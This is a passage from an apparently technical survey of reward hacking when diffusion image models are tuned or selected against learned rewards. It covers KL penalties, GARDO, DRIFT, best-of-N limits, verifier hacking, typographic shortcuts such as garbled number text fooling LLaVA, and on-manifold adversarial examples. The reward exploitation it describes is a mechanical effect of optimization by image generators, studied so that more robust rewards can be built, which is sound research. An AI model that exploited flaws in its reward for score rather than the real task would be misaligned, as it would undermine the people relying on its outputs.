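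An anchor also holds back real improvements if the pretrained model is poor at the task. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw between one and nine objects, then tested it on ten and eleven, which the original model almost never gets right. They trained each model for 2,000 steps.

| Method | Accuracy on trained counts | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
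| GRPO, $\beta = 0.04$ | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The accuracy lost at $\beta = 0.04$ matters because users want correct counts, but a model that reached the optimum of the penalized objective would lose almost none of it. If a correct count earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the reward-tilted optimum multiplies the odds of a correct count by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.04$, that factor is about 70 billion, enough to turn a 1% success rate into near-certainty. The penalty therefore probably slowed training more than it limited the accuracy the model could eventually reach, as the DiffusionNFT runs also suggest. A much stronger penalty would limit that accuracy. At $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only 7.4, and a 1% success rate would rise to 7%.

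GARDO tries to avoid this cost by penalizing only suspicious images. It ranks each batch by the reward being optimized and by two auxiliary rewards, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, and computes

$$U(x) = w(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(w_1(x) + w_2(x)\bigr),$$

where $w$ is the share of the other images that $x$ beats on the optimized reward, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are its shares on the auxiliary ones. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the highest $U$, initially the top 10%. GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current one at least every 100 updates, and gives extra weight to good images that differ from others in their group.

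These are the results after 2,000 steps of training on GenEval:

| Method | GenEval (optimized) | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 |
| GRPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 |

The run with $\beta = 0.01$ also left out the division by the standard deviation in GRPO's advantages, but this omission made little difference when there was no penalty. GARDO matched the unpenalized run's GenEval score and avoided most of the damage. Its held-out scores were still slightly below the pretrained model's, while the ordinary KL run's were above the pretrained model's.

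Once the reference model is replaced, the penalty no longer holds the fine-tuned model near its original starting point, so small steps can add up to a large departure, as they do in the idealized training rounds. GARDO's protection then depends mostly on the auxiliary rewards, which can flag an image only if they score it lower than the optimized reward does. They may miss artifacts, since *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* reports high-scoring images full of artifacts under a wide range of rewards.

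## Natural-looking images that still exploit the reward

Keeping every optimized image typical of the pretrained model would not remove the reward's shortcuts. Best-of-$N$ selection comes close to imposing this constraint, because the unmodified model generates $N$ images for a prompt and the user keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. If that image is a bad choice, the reward model has ranked an ordinary sample too high.

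### How far selection can move

If the model produces some kind of image with probability $q$, best-of-N returns that kind with probability at most $Nq$, because the chance that $N$ draws include one is no higher. With $N = 1{,}000$, grain that appears in one image in a billion will appear in at most one selected image in a million, however high its reward. A KL penalty gives much weaker protection against a rare defect, because it limits only the average log-ratio between the tuned and original models' probabilities.

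The KL divergence from the prior is also small. Let $u$ be the share of the model's images that score below a given one. Without ties, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for ordinary samples, and the highest of $N$ draws has density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or about 5.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $N = 1{,}000$.

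*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. If a model has two equally likely outputs, for example, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however large $N$ is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to continuous outputs and gives conditions under which it is exact. Both papers are about language models, but the argument applies to any model whose outputs can be sampled and scored, including diffusion models.

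In the two-direction Gaussian, the best of 1,000 samples averages about $(2.3, 0.11)$, or 2.3 standard deviations in each direction. Best-of-N would need about $10^{45}$ samples to reach $(10, 0.5)$, the KL-penalized optimum at $\beta = 0.1$. Zhai and colleagues describe best-of-N as less hackable than noise optimization but also less flexible, and both properties follow from this limit on how far selection can reach.

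The limit still allows selected images to be much worse than average. Mroueh proves that if the rewards of ordinary samples have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average reward can rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is $3.4\sigma$ at 5.9 nats. The same inequality applies to a fall in true quality if its tails are equally light, so the bound would allow average quality to fall by 3.4 standard deviations.

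### One score rises and another falls

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested selection on FLUX.1-dev with a search budget of about 96 candidates per prompt. They used DrawBench, a set of 200 varied prompts. The grader in the last column is the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which rated five qualities out of 100, including accuracy to the prompt and visual quality.

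| Score used for selection | Aesthetic Score | CLIP score | ImageReward | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic Score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIP score | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Selecting images for either the Aesthetic Score or the CLIP score lowered the other, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. They say the aesthetic predictor often gives higher scores to stylized images that stray from the prompt, while CLIP gives too little weight to visual quality. The damage was mild, since the grader preferred the selected images in every case. On T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that checks whether images match their prompts, selecting for the Aesthetic Score lowered five of the six measures. The largest drop was in matching textures to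 objects, from 0.629 to 0.583.

Picking the highest-scoring of $N$ samples can exploit the reward even when all of them are ordinary images. Suppose some quality of ordinary samples has correlation $\rho$ with the score, and both follow Gaussian distributions. Selection then shifts that quality by $\rho\, m_N$ standard deviations on average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard Gaussian draws (about 2.5 for 96 candidates and 3.2 for 1,000). If $\rho$ is negative, the quality falls, though slowly as $N$ grows. Rare flaws in the reward can affect selection more abruptly. If one ordinary image in 10,000 gets an absurdly high score, such an image is selected in about 1% of searches with 96 candidates but 63% of searches with 10,000.

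HPSv3 has a similar weakness. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains a language model to choose an image generator's settings, reports that HPSv3 favours attractive images that don't follow the prompt. The safest reward may depend on the setup. *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (2026) uses a predictor to choose the starting noise and finds that gains in HPSv2 and PickScore carry over to other preference scores more often than gains in ImageReward. In Ma and colleagues' test, however, selecting for ImageReward raised every other score.

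*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) tests the scorer more directly. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version tuned by Flow-GRPO on 398 new GenEval-style prompts. A "perfect picker", which has access to the verdicts of two automatic judges, needs about 7.5 images from the original model to match the accuracy of one image from the tuned model. A practical picker, an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, still falls short with 32. Both pickers choose from the same images, so the difference comes from the practical picker's errors on ordinary samples.

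Such errors matter most on hard prompts. Suppose only 5% of the images for a hard prompt are correct, and a picker approves 95% of the correct images and 5% of the incorrect ones. Half of the images it approves are then wrong. In Bhatnagar's first human check, almost all of the gap between best-of-16 and the tuned model came from the 156 prompts that were hard for at least one of the models.

An automated judge can make the same errors as the picker. In human ratings, best-of-16 with the practical picker was 5.5 percentage points less accurate than a single image from the tuned model. A second vision-language model judging the same images showed no gap, because it marked more of the picker's mistakes as correct than people did. A judge based on an object detector, as the tuning reward was, showed a gap about twice as large as the one in human ratings.

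### Satisfying the test without doing the task

Fine-tuning can find similar shortcuts and make them common. In the earlier animal-counting case, Black and colleagues tuned a model with a reward that depended on how LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, described the picture. The tuned model wrote text resembling the requested number. One image had "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

Black and colleagues classify this as a typographic attack, in which writing in an image misleads a model about what the image shows. Animals with garbled lettering above them are a plausible output for Stable Diffusion, so such an image could easily pass a test of whether it looks natural. A reward that counted the turtles would remove this particular shortcut, whereas a stricter prior wouldn't correct LLaVA's count.

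GenEval counts objects but doesn't score most of the rest of the picture, so Liang and colleagues found that a model trained on it alone can drop the background. They report that such shortcuts can appear very early in training and are typically more severe with rule-based rewards than with preference rewards, which tend to produce recurring styles and colours.

An object on a blank background is also an ordinary image, but the prior could help if it constrained how often each kind of image appears. Suppose 5% of the original model's images for a prompt have blank backgrounds, and 90% of these pass the detector's test, while 60% of the others do. Only 7% of the passing images would then have blank backgrounds. Best-of-N with a pass-or-fail reward would return blank backgrounds at about that rate, and so would the ideal KL-penalized model with a very weak penalty.

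Ordinary training can shift the mixture of images much further. If a network can't make every detailed scene pass, drawing blank backgrounds raises its average reward, and without a penalty nothing in the objective favours the original mixture. Checking images one at a time wouldn't prevent this shift.

### Plausible images in a narrow collection

The same problem affects variety. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward and measured variety in three ways: DreamSim diversity, which measures how different the images look from one another; the Vendi Score, which estimates the effective number of distinct images; and recall, which is roughly the share of the original model's range that the new images still cover.

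| Model | PickScore (rescaled) | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.000 | 72.7 |
| GRPO | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.069 | 36.2 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.083 | 39.1 |
| DRIFT | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.172 | 44.0 |

GRPO roughly halved the effective number of distinct images. Recall fell even more, but it would also fall if the images moved outside the original range, so the other two measures are better evidence that the images became less varied. The KL penalty preserved only slightly more variety at nearly the same reward.

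Selection from an unchanged model can also reduce variety. Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.9 nats, the same as a model that produced only a 370th of the prior's images in their original proportions would have. When Ma and colleagues used image classifiers to select samples from an ImageNet model, the samples became much less varied as the search grew, eventually collapsing toward a few kinds of image. The classifiers scored each image separately, so they could not penalize repetition.

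Liu, Li and colleagues propose DRIFT, which trains on groups of images with similar rewards, adds noise to the prompts' embeddings and gives a bonus to images that differ from others in their group. DRIFT achieved a higher reward and more variety than GRPO, so at least some of GRPO's loss of variety was avoidable. But its images were still much less varied than the original model's.

Contrary to a theorem in the paper, the diversity bonus generally changes the optimal model, as it should if the aim is to prevent collapse. By the paper's own formula, the bonus over a whole sampling run reduces to an extra reward for how much the finished image differs from its group.

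The bonus can also be hacked, because noisy or low-quality images can look very different from their neighbours and earn an exaggerated bonus. Liu, Li and colleagues limit its size for this reason. Keeping images typical of the prior would help in this case.

### Classifiers also err on plausible images

Research on image classifiers separates strange inputs from ordinary mistakes in a more controlled way. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, compared attacks that change pixels with attacks that move along the data manifold. One of their datasets had letters in 1,000 fonts, which they shifted, stretched and rotated by known formulas, so they knew the manifold exactly. After a pixel attack, the nearest point on the manifold was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image almost perpendicularly off the manifold.

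To attack along the manifold, they encoded an image as $z$ and searched for a small change $\zeta$ to the code:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta}\; L\bigl(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decoder, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the classifier's loss. The result counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if $y$ is still the correct label. For most datasets, Stutz and colleagues had to learn the decoder, and they trained a separate one for each class to help preserve the label. On-manifold examples were harder to find than pixel attacks, but they existed in every dataset. Some removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

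As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together with the classifier's error on ordinary test images, while the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors. Keeping inputs on the manifold would therefore block the pixel attacks but leave mistakes that only a better classifier could correct.

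Reward models probably make such mistakes too, as the best-of-N results also suggest. But the classifier experiments don't show how common the mistakes are. They used small images, and the learned decoders were imperfect, producing mostly unrealistic examples for faces. They also allowed only small changes to the code, whereas reward optimization can move much further along the manifold.

A reward model also has no correct label to check against, so the equivalent of an on-manifold adversarial example would be a plausible change that raises the score but that people don't see as an improvement. More data should reduce random errors of this kind, but it won't fix ratings that measure the wrong thing. If raters prefer artworks, optimizing for a predictor that matches them perfectly will still turn photographs of animals into drawings.

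### Why a broader reward helps

Tightening the prior limits both the gains and the side effects. In the Gaussian model of selection, reducing $N$ shrinks $m_N$, which multiplies both. Changing the reward changes its correlations with other image qualities, so a quality that used to fall can rise.

Ma and colleagues ranked candidate images separately by the Aesthetic Score, the CLIP score and ImageReward, then chose the image with the best average rank. This achieved 46% of the largest aesthetic gain and 55% of the largest CLIP gain, and the grader rated these images highest. On T2I-CompBench, however, choosing by ImageReward alone worked better than combining the scores in every category, because the combination gave weight to aesthetics, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

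Liang and colleagues' joint training on several rewards ended with lower GenEval and HPS scores than training on each reward alone. The scores may be lower partly because the model could no longer use some shortcuts, but the rewards can also conflict with each other.

Combining rewards can't correct an error they all share. In the artifact test from *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, the object detector scored the clean and flawed images the same in 143 of 202 pairs, and the language model trained to check prompts did so in 149. Adding either to another reward would do little to discourage those flaws. At least one reward has to detect the defect, which is why ArtifactReward improved realism when combinations of existing rewards had not solved the problem.

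*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) suggests using search to find cases a scorer judges badly, then training a more robust scorer on them. Stutz and colleagues' results offer some support for this, because training a classifier on its on-manifold adversarial examples reduced its ordinary errors, especially when the decoder was accurate.

A better scorer may already have helped in Bhatnagar's study. In the second check, which used the same image generator but a scorer almost five times larger, the gap people saw between best-of-16 and the tuned model narrowed to 2.3 points, although part of this may be chance.

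A constraint that allows only typical samples from the prior can also exclude correct images, because for some prompts a correct image is an unusual sample. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person looking through eight images from the original model found a correct one for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the tuned model was correct for 92%. The tuned model also solved 20 prompts that the original failed in 128 attempts, and the original solved only half of these when given 1,024 attempts.
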